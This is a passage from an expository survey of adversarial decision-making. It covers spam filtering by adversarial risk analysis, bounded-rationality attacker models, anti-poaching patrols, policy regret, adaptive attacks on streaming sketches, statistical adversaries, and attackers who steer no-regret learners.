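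| How the attacker chooses | What the defender must assess, besides her own payoffs and risks |
|---|---|
| Without thinking about her | How often he makes each attack, from past data or experts |
| By guessing what she will do | His payoffs, his estimates of risk and his guess about her |
| By working out what she will do | His payoffs and estimates of risk, what he thinks hers are, and what he thinks she expects of him |
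| By looking for an equilibrium | His payoffs and estimates of risk, and what he thinks hers are |

### A spam filter built on a forecast

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, applied the method to the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, whose filter treats it as certain which messages the spammer would turn into a given message x′. Naveiro and colleagues instead weight each possible original x by the probability that he would make the change:

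P(x′ | spam) = Σ P(he turns x into x′) × P(x | spam).

With full knowledge of the spammer, every weight would be 0 or 1 and the formula would reduce to the earlier one.

They tested this on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, recording only which of 54 words each email contained. They trained on three-quarters of the emails, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The simulated spammer could add one word to each spam message. His payoff was 5 if the message got through and −5 if it didn't, minus 0.5 if he added a word.

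| Filter | Test mail | Accuracy | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Unaltered | 88.6% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes | Attacked | 76.1% | 50% |
| Forecasting filter | Attacked | 91.9% | 17.7% |

The forecasting filter also blocked only 1.9 per cent of legitimate mail. (The published figure for naive Bayes is 68 per cent, which must be a misplaced decimal point, since its accuracy implies about 7.)

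Naveiro and colleagues explain why a filter under attack can beat an ordinary filter that nobody is attacking. Adding a word takes so little effort that a spammer will almost always do it. The filter therefore gives little weight to the possibility that a message is unaltered spam, so it lets through some legitimate messages that look like spam. Part of the gain thus depends on the spammer actually attacking.

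They then let the attacker add two words and tried three collections of email. To save time, the filter considered only a random sample of half the messages that could have led to the one it was judging. Its accuracy was 90 per cent on the first collection, compared with 72 per cent for naive Bayes. It scored 82 per cent against 53 on mail from the energy company Enron, and 96 per cent against 80 on a linguistics mailing list. On the last two collections, naive Bayes missed every spam message.

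In these tests the defender's beliefs were centred on the spammer's true payoffs, which made her task easier. In a further experiment, Naveiro and colleagues changed the spammer's own estimate of his chance of being caught so that it no longer matched her assumption. They compared their forecasting filter with a game-theoretic one that treated her assumption as certain. When the spammer behaved much as expected, the two filters did about equally well, though the forecasting filter did worse if she had allowed for too much uncertainty. When he was further from her assumption, the forecasting filter did better, and its accuracy stayed above 87 per cent throughout. This is good evidence for allowing for uncertainty about that estimate. It is weaker evidence about other errors, because he was still maximising his expected payoff and choosing from a list of attacks that she had.

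Computing time also limits the method. If a spammer can add or remove any of n words, there are 2ⁿ possible alterations, so the defender has to use what she knows about spam to narrow down which ones she considers.

### Attackers who choose well but not perfectly

Even with the right payoffs and beliefs, a forecast will be wrong if the attacker doesn't pick his best option. The quantal response model assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. If attack a is worth U(a) to him, he chooses it with probability

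q(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b)), where the sum runs over every attack b.

The number λ measures how closely the attacker follows his payoffs. At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows he approaches a best response.

Small mistakes by the attacker can badly hurt a defender who has planned for none. In the message game where A earns the attacker 1 and B earns him 3, the defender did well against a perfect best-responder by screening A with probability 0.26. His expected payoff is then 0.74 from A and 0.78 from B. With λ = 5, this difference is so small that he sends A 45 per cent of the time, and she loses 1.62 on average instead of 0.52. If she allows for his errors, she does best to screen A with probability of about 0.39. He then sends A only 6 per cent of the time, and her average loss is 0.88.

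*Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) developed ways to compute defences against such attackers and tested them on human subjects. A later version of the model replaces each target's expected payoff with a weighted sum of the chance that it is guarded, the reward for a successful attack and the penalty for a failed one, with weights fitted to people's choices. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) reports that this version predicted attacks more accurately.

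In a later set of experiments, the model's fitted weight on guarding was always positive, which implied that people preferred better-guarded targets, although they actually attacked targets with moderate to very low protection. The researchers concluded that people overestimate high probabilities and underestimate low and medium ones, and added a curve to the model to allow for this. They also found that people who had succeeded at one kind of target tended to return to similar ones, while people who had failed tended to avoid them.

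In *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, Liu and Halpern (2023) paid 94 online workers to each play two 100-round games as a poacher. In every round, the player chose one of three to five sites, knowing how likely each was to have a rhino, while a program playing the ranger chose a site to guard. Players gained a point for catching a rhino and lost a point if the ranger was at the site they chose. They received ten cents a point on top of a dollar for taking part.

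Most players visited sites roughly in proportion to the chance of finding a rhino, a habit psychologists call probability matching, rather than best-responding or playing the equilibrium. A second group seemed to expect the ranger to match probabilities and adjusted for it. A third visited all the sites equally or stuck to one, perhaps to finish quickly. Players returned to the same site 49 per cent of the time after catching a rhino and 35 per cent of the time after the ranger caught them.

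Some departures from best response may be sensible. In Liu and Halpern's simulations, a poacher who gave extra weight to the sites where he had been caught did better against a ranger who was also learning. In one set of games, counting each capture twice raised his average score from 0.098 to 0.165. A defender who treats every such departure as a mistake may therefore underestimate an attacker who is coping well with a changing defence.

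In *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) say that researchers haven't agreed on which model of human error to use, and propose training a neural network on the attacker's past behaviour instead. They trained theirs on 5,000 simulated examples per game. Real data are scarcer. A widely used set of human experiments, described in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019), has 30 to 45 attacks for each of 88 games. The same paper found that, on these data, a model of the attacker trained to produce good defences usually served the defender better than one trained to predict attacks.

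### What poachers do

Paid volunteers have little at stake, so records of real poaching are valuable. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) studies patrols in two Ugandan national parks from 2010 to 2016. Poachers there have little chance to observe a patrol strategy directly. Of 89,491 patrol observations in one park, 2,063 recorded signs of poaching and only 111 were sightings of poachers. A poacher is more likely to learn of a patrol by finding his snare gone.

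They divided the parks into one-kilometre squares and estimated how earlier patrols affected the chance of finding poaching in each square. They controlled for how attractive the square was to poachers and for current patrol effort, since rangers who walk further find more snares. More patrolling in one period was associated with less poaching in the next, in both parks and over every time span they tried. Past discoveries of poaching, which usually meant removing snares, had a larger effect than distance walked in six of eight comparisons.

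The poachers seem to have moved rather than stopped. In the park where Xu, Perrault and colleagues tested this, a square had more poaching when there were more discoveries in neighbouring squares. This evidence is weaker, because poaching that rose and fell across a whole district would produce the same pattern.

Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, planned patrols around a model learnt from such records, without assuming that poachers best-respond. They trained it on three years of data and tested it on the fourth. They measured how often the model ranked a square where rangers found poaching above one where they didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Their preferred version averaged 0.70 and 0.72 in the Ugandan parks and 0.78 in a Cambodian sanctuary. In field tests, rangers found poaching in 38 squares of one Ugandan park and removed over 1,000 snares from the sanctuary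 in a month. The forecasts were clearly useful, though well short of reliable. The paper also reports a 30 per cent gain in snares detected from avoiding areas where the model was unsure, but this was calculated within the model rather than counted in the field.

### When the forecast is wrong

Forecasts based on the same records go out of date. The parks had up to 18 years of data, but Xu, Gholami and colleagues found that earlier years were "increasingly less predictive" of later ones. Parks hire more rangers, prices for illegal goods rise, and logging changes the landscape. In the Cambodian sanctuary, the model's score fell from 0.85 in 2017 to 0.68 in 2018. If rangers follow the forecasts, poachers will respond, which will also make the old data less useful.

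An attacker can do this deliberately. Banks and colleagues describe a simple forecast in which the defender counts his past attacks of each type, starting each count at a small number. Suppose she starts both counts at 1, and 90 of the first 100 messages are type B. She puts the chance of an A at 11/102 and screens B. If he then sends only A, her forecast passes 1/3 only after 35 messages have got through, for a total loss of 140. She could react sooner by discounting old data, but her forecasts would then rest on fewer observations.

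She may also have the wrong probabilities. Suppose the attacker can see how often she screens A, and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a successful A earns him 3 instead of 1. Her best choice is to screen A slightly more than a quarter of the time, and she expects to lose about 0.75. If half of all attackers really value A at 3, her expected loss is about 1.75. The minimax strategy would have held it to 4/3 without any forecast. Some researchers therefore prefer to limit the damage from an attacker's mistakes without predicting them. If the attacker departs from his best attack, MATCH, a method described by De Nittis and Trovò, limits the defender's extra loss to a chosen multiple of the attacker's own loss from departing.

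Supporters of forecasting can reply that equilibrium and worst-case methods also rely on beliefs, which are less explicit. An equilibrium calculation is a forecast that assigns probability 1 to one set of payoffs. A worst-case defender who trains an image classifier against small pixel changes assumes that attackers will make such changes, and she attaches no probability to being wrong. She also has to estimate her own losses.

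This reply is fair about payoffs, but if the list of moves and the losses are right, the minimax guarantee holds whatever the attacker believes, and a forecast offers nothing comparable. Forecasting doesn't solve the problem of unlisted moves either. The spam filter of Naveiro and colleagues, for example, covered only attacks that added one or two words. But a defender who writes her probabilities down can vary them to see which ones matter. In the last example, her best defence changes only if she puts the chance that A earns the attacker 3 above 20 per cent. If she is confident that the chance is well below that, she needn't estimate it more precisely.

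## Does adapting over time give the attacker more power?

A defender who plays her minimax strategy, with a fresh hidden draw each round, has the same guarantee against an attacker who has seen all her past play as against one who has seen none. Yet Lowd and Meek's spammers got far more mail past a filter once they had probed it. Theorists have studied how much adapting helps the attacker in three other settings, and the answer differs in each. In online learning, where a learner chooses repeatedly and sees her losses, an adaptive attacker can make one natural standard impossible to meet. In streaming, where a program summarises data too large to store, he can break popular methods, though designers can often repair them. In statistics, he gains surprisingly little by seeing the data before he corrupts them.

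Part of the disagreement is over what "adaptive" means. In online learning, an adaptive attacker reacts to the learner's past actions; in streaming, to the program's past answers; and in statistics, to the sample the defender has drawn. An oblivious attacker has to choose without this information.

### Regret and policy regret

In each round t of an online learning problem, the defender chooses an action Xₜ and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. Arora, Dekel and Tewari write this loss as fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), so it can depend on all her actions so far. The attacker can then fix all the functions before play begins without losing any power, because each function specifies his response to every possible history of her actions. The attacker is called oblivious if fₜ depends only on her current action.

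The usual measure of her performance compares her with the best single action y:

Regret = max over y of E[ Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) ].

In the second sum, she plays y in round t, but the attacker is still reacting to her real actions in the earlier rounds. This makes no difference if he is oblivious. If he is adaptive, the comparison is with a situation that could never arise, in which he responds to one sequence of actions while she secretly plays another. Arora and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, which lets him respond to y as well:

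Policy regret = E[ Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

An extreme case shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a mail provider can screen type A or type B, and a spammer decides after the first round whether the provider is worth attacking. The provider loses nothing in the first round and doesn't know how its choice in that round will affect later ones. If it screens A in the first round, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does, but if it screens B, it never loses anything.

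If she tosses a coin in the first round and plays 1,001 rounds, her expected loss is 500. Her ordinary regret is zero, because in every round both actions would have led to the same loss, given what she had already done. But she would have lost nothing by always screening B, so her policy regret is 500. In general, if she screens A first with probability p, her policy regret after T rounds is p(T − 1).

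She could avoid this spammer by always starting with B, but another spammer could punish her for starting with B. Arora and colleagues proved that for every learning method there is an attacker against whom policy regret grows in proportion to T, so no method can guarantee low policy regret against attackers with unlimited memory.

This doesn't contradict the minimax guarantee. The spammer must have an attack that makes her lose 1 whatever she screens, so the minimax value of the game is 1, and she never loses more than that per round. Policy regret measures how much less she would have lost by steering him towards something harmless. That is a harsh standard here, since she had one chance to steer him and no way of knowing how.

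Less contrived attackers can exploit particular methods in a similar way. EXP3, a popular method, keeps a probability for each action and lowers it when the action does badly. An attacker can run his own copy of EXP3 and set the loss of each action equal to its current probability. The more likely action then has the higher loss, so the probabilities even out, and with two actions the defender loses about half a point per round. If she had stuck to either action, his copy would have kept lowering that action's probability, and her losses would have shrunk with it.

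Low ordinary regret can even be a bad sign, because a method may achieve it by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", as Arora and colleagues put it. Suppose some action provokes the attacker into giving every action the same high loss in the next round. A learner who keeps playing that action has almost no regret, because no other action would have done better against those losses.

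### Attackers with short memories

The impossibility result depends on an attacker who never forgets the first round. If his reactions depend only on her last m actions and her current one, she can keep policy regret low with a simple change to an ordinary learning method:

1. She divides the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
2. At the start of each batch, the method picks an action, and she plays it throughout the batch.
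3. At the end, she gives the method the average loss over the batch as if it came from a single round, and the method updates once.

After the first m rounds of a batch, the attacker remembers nothing but the current action. Her loss from then on is what she would have suffered by playing that action from the beginning, which is the comparison policy regret requires. If the method has ordinary regret R(J) over J rounds, Arora and colleagues showed that her policy regret is at most

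τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the method's own regret, with each batch counting as τ rounds. The second allows for up to m rounds at the start of each batch in which the attacker is still reacting to earlier actions. The third allows for an incomplete batch at the end.

Over a million rounds, a method whose regret over J rounds is √J, ignoring constants, has an ordinary regret of 1,000. Against an attacker who remembers one earlier round, using the method with batches of 100 rounds gives a policy regret of at most 10,000 + 10,000 + 100, or about 0.02 a round. If the attacker remembers 50 rounds, the bound rises to about 0.51 a round, which is nearly worthless. Batches of 2,000 reduce it to about 0.07, but the learner then has to keep the same action for 2,000 rounds at a time.

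With the best batch length, policy regret grows as T^(2/3) rather than √T. Arora and colleagues didn't know whether another method could do better. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018), Dekel and others showed in 2014 that no method can improve on T^(2/3) if the learner sees only the loss of the action she took.

A learner can also do perfectly by one measure and terribly by the other. In a game that Arora, Dinitz and colleagues describe, she earns rewards instead of suffering losses. After two identical actions, she earns 1/2 for repeating the action again and 1 for switching. After two different actions, she earns nothing whatever she does. If she alternates every round, she earns nothing and has no ordinary regret. If she never switches, she earns 1/2 a round and has no policy regret, but her ordinary regret is also 1/2 a round, because at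 every point switching would have earned her 1. (The paper goes further and describes the two goals as incompatible in this game. That seems to be a slip, since playing each action twice before switching also averages 1/2 a round and leaves her with no regret of either kind.)

This environment has no interests of its own, whereas a spammer wants to make money. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved that the conflict largely disappears when both sides use ordinary low-regret methods that are also stable, meaning that a few changes in the opponent's recent moves barely alter what the method does next. EXP3 is stable. The attacker would then have behaved much the same if the defender had played differently for a while, so ordinary regret is a fair guide to what her losses would have been. The result covers an attacker who reacts to a limited number of recent rounds, but not a spammer who gives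 up on a provider for good.

Policy regret also has a weakness, because it compares the defender only with fixed actions. Suppose the attacker in the zero-sum message game always sends the type the defender didn't screen last time. If she always screens A, she loses 2 a round and has no policy regret, because she would lose 4 a round by always screening B. But if she alternates, she blocks everything. Malik, Li and Singh (2022) use a similar example in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* to argue for comparing the learner with the best possible sequence of actions.

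Competing with the best sequence can be hopeless even when the attacker's memory is short. In another of their examples, the learner loses 1 in every round unless she has just played a secret sequence, like the code of a combination lock. With two actions and a code of length 30, there are about a billion codes to try. Malik and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the loss from an action depends only on how often she has used it in the last m rounds. With K actions, regret against the best sequence then grows as about mK√T.

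### How answers leak a sketch's randomness

Attackers can exploit streaming algorithms in a different way. Suppose an internet provider wants to know whether its traffic is coming mainly from a few addresses, but there are too many addresses to count packets for each. Let xᵢ be the number of packets from address i. The sum of squares Σxᵢ² is a useful measure of concentration. One packet from each of a hundred addresses gives 100, while a hundred packets from one address give 10,000.

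A linear sketch replaces the long list of counts x with a much shorter list Ax, where A is a random matrix with one column per address and few rows. The simplest version, which Alon, Matias and Szegedy published in 1999, needs only one row. Each address i gets a random sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1, and the program stores the single number

Z = Σ sᵢxᵢ.

A packet from address i changes Z by sᵢ, and Z² is the estimate. If two addresses have counts of 3 and 4, Z is 7 or −7 when their signs match and 1 or −1 when they don't. So Z² is 49 or 1, with an average of 25, which is 3² + 4². In practice, the program averages many rows to reduce the error.

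The estimate is right on average only if the traffic does not depend on the signs. Woodruff and Zhou (2026) describe in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* how an attacker who sees only the estimates can break this condition. Suppose he has sent 10 packets from one address, and Z is 10. He sends one packet from a new address. If the estimate rises from 100 to 121, the two addresses have the same sign, and he moves on to another address. If it falls to 81, the signs differ, and he sends a second packet from the same address, which lowers the estimate to 64.

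Suppose the attacker tries 20 new addresses, whose signs alternately match and differ. The ten matching addresses add 10 to Z and the other ten subtract 20, so the estimate is now zero. The true sum of squares is 10² + 10 × 1² + 10 × 2² = 150.

Adding rows to the sketch slows the attacker down but doesn't stop him. The number of packets he needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows, and with probability at least 9/10 he pushes the estimate below half the true value.

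Random sampling can fail in the same way if the attacker sees which items the defender keeps. He first submits the number 0.5. If she keeps it, he next submits the midpoint of the upper half of the range from 0 to 1, and otherwise the midpoint of the lower half. He then keeps halving the remaining range by the same rule. Each new number is larger than everything she has kept and smaller than everything she has thrown away. She ends up with the smallest numbers in the whole stream, so her sample median is far too low.

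The signs fail both parts of Carlini and colleagues' test for a secret. The attacker can work them out from the answers, and the program can't easily replace them, because to give address i a new sign it would need xᵢ, which it never stored.

### Switching sketches or hiding them

If packets only add to the counts, the sum of squares can only grow. Going from one to a billion in steps of 10 per cent takes about 217 steps, so a defender who gives a rounded answer has to change it only a few hundred times, however many packets it takes to get there. Researchers call the number of changes the flip number. For a permitted error of ε, it is roughly (log n)/ε, where n is the number of addresses.

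Sketch switching, a method by Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram, Woodruff and Yogev, uses this fact. The defender starts as many independent sketches as the flip number and feeds every packet to all of them. She consults only the first, and keeps publishing the same answer until it is too far from that sketch's estimate. She then publishes a new answer, retires the sketch and consults the next. While the published answer stays the same, the attacker can do no better than if he had planned his packets in advance, so the sketch in use remains accurate. She stops using each sketch once she publishes an answer that could reveal anything about its signs.

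Another repair uses differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. It requires that changing one person's record alter the probability of any published result by only a small factor, apart from a tiny allowance. Hassidim and colleagues treated the random signs of each sketch as one person's record. The defender runs many sketches at once and publishes a noisy version of their median answer, which reveals little about any one sketch. The total leakage grows with the square root of the number of new answers, so the number of sketches she needs is proportional to the square root of the flip number.

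For estimating a sum of squares to within 1 per cent, switching takes about 100 times as much memory as an ordinary sketch and the privacy method about 10 times as much, ignoring logarithmic factors. The logarithmic factors are large enough that the privacy method is probably worth using only when the answer has to change very often. Woodruff and Zhou also describe a method that mostly estimates how much the value has changed since an earlier point, instead of starting again each time. This reduces the extra memory needed for robustness to logarithmic factors.

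Deletions make the problem much harder. An attacker who can add a packet to the count and then remove it can move the true value between zero and one as often as he likes, so the flip number can be as large as the length of the stream. With the privacy method, memory then grows with the square root of that length. Woodruff and Zhou report that, on long enough streams, any linear sketch that withstands an adaptive attacker needs memory that grows as a power of n, while an ordinary one needs only a power of log n.

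The monograph also presents a non-linear method that avoids this limit, estimating the sum of squares robustly with memory that grows only as a power of log n. Until recently, the limit seemed to apply to streaming algorithms in general, because the best known methods for long streams with deletions were all linear sketches. Researchers have since extended the non-linear method to sums of lower powers, but they don't know whether anything similar is possible for powers above two.

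For some tasks, adapting gives the attacker more power even without deletions. Suppose a program has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, while the links arrive one at a time. If no point has more than Δ links, a program with memory roughly proportional to the number of points can do this with Δ + 1 colours against an oblivious attacker. An adaptive attacker looks at the colouring, links two points of the same colour, and asks for a new colouring. With the same memory, the program needs on the order of Δ² colours against this attacker, ignoring logarithmic factors. For Δ = 100, that is about 10,000 colours instead of 101.

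Limited memory can hurt an online learner too. Woodruff and Zhou cite a result about a learner who chooses among n experts' advice. She can keep regret low with very little memory against an oblivious attacker, but she needs memory of at least about √n for her average regret to shrink at all against an adaptive one.

### When seeing the data hardly helps

Someone may tamper with the data a defender collects to train a filter. Statisticians distinguish two versions of this attacker. An oblivious attacker changes the population before the sample is drawn, for instance by replacing up to a tenth of it. An adaptive attacker looks at a clean sample first and then replaces up to a tenth of that sample.

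Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, asked whether an attacker who sees the sample before corrupting it is stronger than one who must act beforehand. The attacker who sees the sample can be stronger against an unmodified program. For example, suppose a program accepts a large sample of coin tosses only if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An attacker who has to bias the coin beforehand can barely move the chance of acceptance from 1 in 100, but one who sees the tosses can always make the program accept by changing at most 50 of them.

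They proposed subsampling as a remedy. The defender collects m data points instead of the n her program needs. After the attacker has tampered with the data, she runs the program on n points chosen at random from the m. In the coin example, she might collect a million tosses and use 10,000 of them. An attacker with a small budget can shift the share of heads slightly, but he can't control the last two digits of the count in a subsample she hasn't drawn yet.

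Blanc and colleagues proved that this works when the attacker can only add points. They also showed that programs which use the data only through approximate averages don't need the remedy at all. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved it for every kind of tampering that one can describe by a price for turning one data point into another and a limit on the average price. It is enough to collect

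m = O( n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴ )

points. Here d is the largest number of values a single point can end up with, and ε is the permitted difference between what the two attackers can achieve. More exactly, for any yes-or-no test of the program's output, the best chance either attacker has of producing a "yes" differs by at most ε. If the attacker can only delete points, d is 2, since each point either stays or goes.

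Blanc and Valiant show why this can't be proved in the natural way, by finding for every adaptive attack an oblivious attack that produces the same subsamples. Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin and the attacker may change half of them. He makes the whole sample heads or tails, whichever takes fewer changes. A subsample of two is then always two heads or two tails, each half the time. No single biased coin behaves like this, because any coin that can land either way also produces mixed pairs.

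But a random choice between two oblivious attackers reproduces it, if one uses a coin that always lands heads and the other a coin that always lands tails. Blanc and Valiant proved that subsampling makes every adaptive attack look nearly like a random mixture of oblivious attackers. A mixture can't succeed more often than the best attacker in it, because its success rate is an average of theirs. So a program that withstands every oblivious attacker also withstands the mixture, and therefore nearly withstands the adaptive attack.

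The mixture comes from fixing the values of a few points in the corrupted sample. By the pinning lemma, this makes most small groups of the remaining points nearly independent of one another, so a small subsample looks like independent draws from a single population. A few fixed values also reveal little about a large original sample, so that population is usually close to one an oblivious attacker could have produced within his budget. Each way of fixing the values corresponds to one oblivious attacker in the mixture.

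A "polynomially larger" sample can still be far too large to collect. With n = 100, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about half a trillion points, ignoring the constant. This is an upper bound, and subsampling may work with far fewer points, but the defender can't always avoid a substantial increase.

Suppose a learner wants to estimate the size of a population by counting repeated draws of the same member. With 5,000 draws from a population of a million, she expects about 12 repeats. An adaptive attacker who may delete 1 per cent of her sample can remove all the repeats, and he can keep doing this until the sample reaches about 20,000 draws. In general, Blanc and Valiant showed that the sample she needs grows roughly with the square root of the population if the attacker is oblivious, and roughly in proportion to the population if he is adaptive.

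The equivalence can also fail if a data point can take infinitely many values. Blanc and Valiant cite a later result in which a learner can succeed with a finite sample if the attacker adding points is oblivious, but not if the attacker is adaptive.

### What separates the cases

| Setting | Does the defender reuse hidden randomness? | Do earlier rounds change later ones? | What adaptation adds |
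|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax play in a fixed zero-sum game | No | No | Nothing to the guaranteed limit on loss |
| Online learning, unlimited memory | Makes no difference | Yes, permanently | Policy regret can grow in proportion to T |
| Online learning, memory of m rounds | Makes no difference | Yes, for m rounds | Policy regret of T^(2/3) |
| Linear sketch | Yes | Yes, through the stored summary | Large errors, unless she adds protection |
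| Corrupted sample | No | There is only one round | A polynomially larger sample at most, if d is finite |

Random sampling is a weakness in a stream, where the attacker sees whether the defender kept one item before he chooses the next. It is a remedy in the statistical setting, where he finishes the attack before she draws the subsample. The attacker can learn nothing useful from the defender's random choice if she makes it after the attack or makes a new one for every attack.

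New randomness doesn't help the mail provider whose first action decided the outcome, because the spammer wasn't exploiting a secret of hers and she can't replay the first round. She would need some assurance that he forgets her past actions or reacts to them only gradually.

A deployed spam filter has some features of each setting. Between updates it is a fixed rule that answers any number of queries, so a spammer can learn it as he would learn the signs in a sketch. The provider could copy sketch switching by training several filters on separate data and retiring each one after a set number of queries. But the proof for sketches relies on an answer that rarely has to change, whereas a filter must classify each message separately.

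Subsampling could protect a single round of training if the provider can collect a large sample and the spammers can tamper with only part of it. The theorem doesn't cover later rounds, in which spammers respond to the new filter and so change the population the provider samples from.

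## Can an attacker exploit a defender's learning rule?

An attacker who knows how a defender updates her filter can vary his messages over time to steer her later choices of filter. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, she should assume that he does know. If she tries to infer his goal, he can also mislead her by acting as if he had a different one.

### What any learner concedes

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies the steering of a defender who uses a no-regret method, meaning that her average regret shrinks towards zero whatever the attacker does. The attacker is the leader, so his Stackelberg value V is the most he could earn per round if he committed to a mixed strategy and she best-responded to it.

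He can earn very nearly V per round against any no-regret method, without knowing which one she uses. He repeats his Stackelberg mixture in every round, adjusted slightly so that one response is strictly best for her and every other response costs her at least some fixed amount. A no-regret learner can afford that cost in only a vanishing share of the rounds. (The proof assumes that she has no redundant actions, meaning none that a mixture of her other actions always matches or beats.)

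A defender who simply learns from the attacks therefore lets the attacker act as the Stackelberg leader. In the general-sum message game, this raises the attacker's payoff from 3/4 to about 2 per round. The protections described below only prevent him from getting more than a leader would.

The result requires a single learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners who mainly want to coordinate with each other. They settle on a combination of moves that gives a third player a payoff of 0, although another combination would suit them equally well and give him 1. He can still secure a lower value, one that allows for correlation between the learners' moves.

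### Steering a learner who follows averages

Against many common methods the attacker can earn more than V. Multiplicative weights, for example, plays each action with a probability proportional to

exp(η × the action's total payoff so far),

where η is the learning rate. Deng and colleagues call such methods mean-based, because they rarely play an action whose past total is well behind the best. EXP3 is another.

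Their example uses the following game, with the attacker's payoff first and the defender's second. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Defender plays Left | Defender plays Mid | Defender plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Attacker plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The attacker wants the defender to play Right while he plays Bottom, but he can't arrange this by committing to a strategy. If he plays Bottom more than half the time, her best response is Mid and he gets −2. If he plays it half the time or less, neither Left nor Right gives him more than 0 on average. His Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

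Now suppose he plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a defender who always picks the action with the highest total so far. The totals she sees are:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The defender plays Left until about round 550, and the attacker earns nothing. She then plays Right for about 450 rounds, and he earns 2 each time, or 900 in all. Mid would be much better for her throughout the second half, but its cumulative payoff doesn't recover from the first half until the last round. With multiplicative weights she switches more gradually, but in a long game the attacker still averages close to 1 a round if the small payoff is close enough to zero.

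The defender ends with no regret, because she earned about 0 in total and the best single action would also have earned 0. She has also done no worse than her minimax guarantee, which is 0 in this game. More generally, a no-regret learner's average loss can't stay above her minimax value. Steering deprives her of the chance to do better, and the attacker may gain far more from it than she could have prevented by looking at her own regret.

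Any method that relies on totals has this weakness. Deng and colleagues describe the learner's state as a point whose coordinates are her actions' totals. Each attack moves the point, so the attacker can spend some rounds pushing it to a place from which the way back is long and profitable for him. Methods with low regret on every interval can also be exploited. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes one based on gradient steps. In a game with three actions per side, an attacker can earn about 1/2 per round against it, although his Stackelberg value is 1/3.

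### Why swap regret protects the defender

Ordinary regret compares the defender with one action played throughout. Swap regret asks whether she should have replaced each action, wherever she used it, with some other. If bₜ is her action in round t and rₜ(b) is what action b would have earned in that round, then

Swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [ rₜ(π(bₜ)) − rₜ(bₜ) ],

where π assigns a replacement to every action. In the example above, she played Right only when the attacker was playing Bottom. Replacing Right with Mid would have earned her 1 more in each of those 450 rounds, so her swap regret is about 450.

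Deng and colleagues proved that an attacker can't average more than V in the long run against a method whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. In the rounds where the defender played a given action b, the attacker's moves average out to some mixed strategy. If her swap regret is low and she played b often, b must be nearly a best response to that mixture, since otherwise she would have gained by replacing it. V is the most he can earn from any mixture to which she best-responds, so he averages at most about V in those rounds. The actions she rarely played account for too few rounds to change his overall average much.

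If the defender has only two actions, as in both message games, ordinary no-regret methods are enough. She could replace A with B, replace B with A, or exchange the two, and her regret for exchanging them is the sum of her regrets for the two replacements. In zero-sum games, too, any no-regret method holds the attacker to V in the long run.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved that low swap regret is also necessary. If a method can have swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an attacker earns R/2 more than his Stackelberg value over the whole game. In each round of this game, the attacker receives half of what the defender would have gained by making the best replacement. When she best-responds to a fixed mixture, no replacement helps her, so his Stackelberg value is at most 0. When he plays the sequence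 that produces regret R, his payoffs add up to R/2. These payoffs are artificial, so a method with high swap regret may still be safe against the attackers a particular defender faces.

Low swap regret is quite easy to obtain. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews a construction by Blum and Mansour that turns any no-regret method into one with low swap regret, though the resulting method learns more slowly. With N actions, the standard bound on total regret over T rounds is about √(T log N), while their bound on swap regret is about √(TN log N). A defender choosing among 100 filter settings may therefore need 100 times as many rounds to bring average swap regret down to the same level.

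### Private information and limited budgets

The protection is harder to obtain when the defender has private information. Suppose she learns each morning which of several servers holds valuable data, and the attacker knows only the odds. Mansour and colleagues call this information her type, and they found games in which an attacker can beat his Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round even if she runs a separate low-swap-regret method for each type.

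The grouping argument fails here. The defender's action for each type is a good response to the attacker's average play over some set of rounds, but that set differs from type to type. Her responses for all types together may therefore not be the best response to any single mixture, and the attacker's Stackelberg value limits what he can earn only when they are.

Their remedy, polytope swap regret, works with complete plans, each of which specifies an action for every type. Many random choices among plans can produce the same mixed behaviour by the defender in a round. Polytope swap regret measures how much she would have gained by replacing each plan with another, using the random choices that make this gain smallest. Keeping this regret low is enough to hold the attacker to his Stackelberg value. Mansour and colleagues conjectured that low polytope swap regret is also necessary, but could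 prove this only for a weaker measure. The running time of their method grows with the number of plans, which is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 with 3 actions and 10 types.

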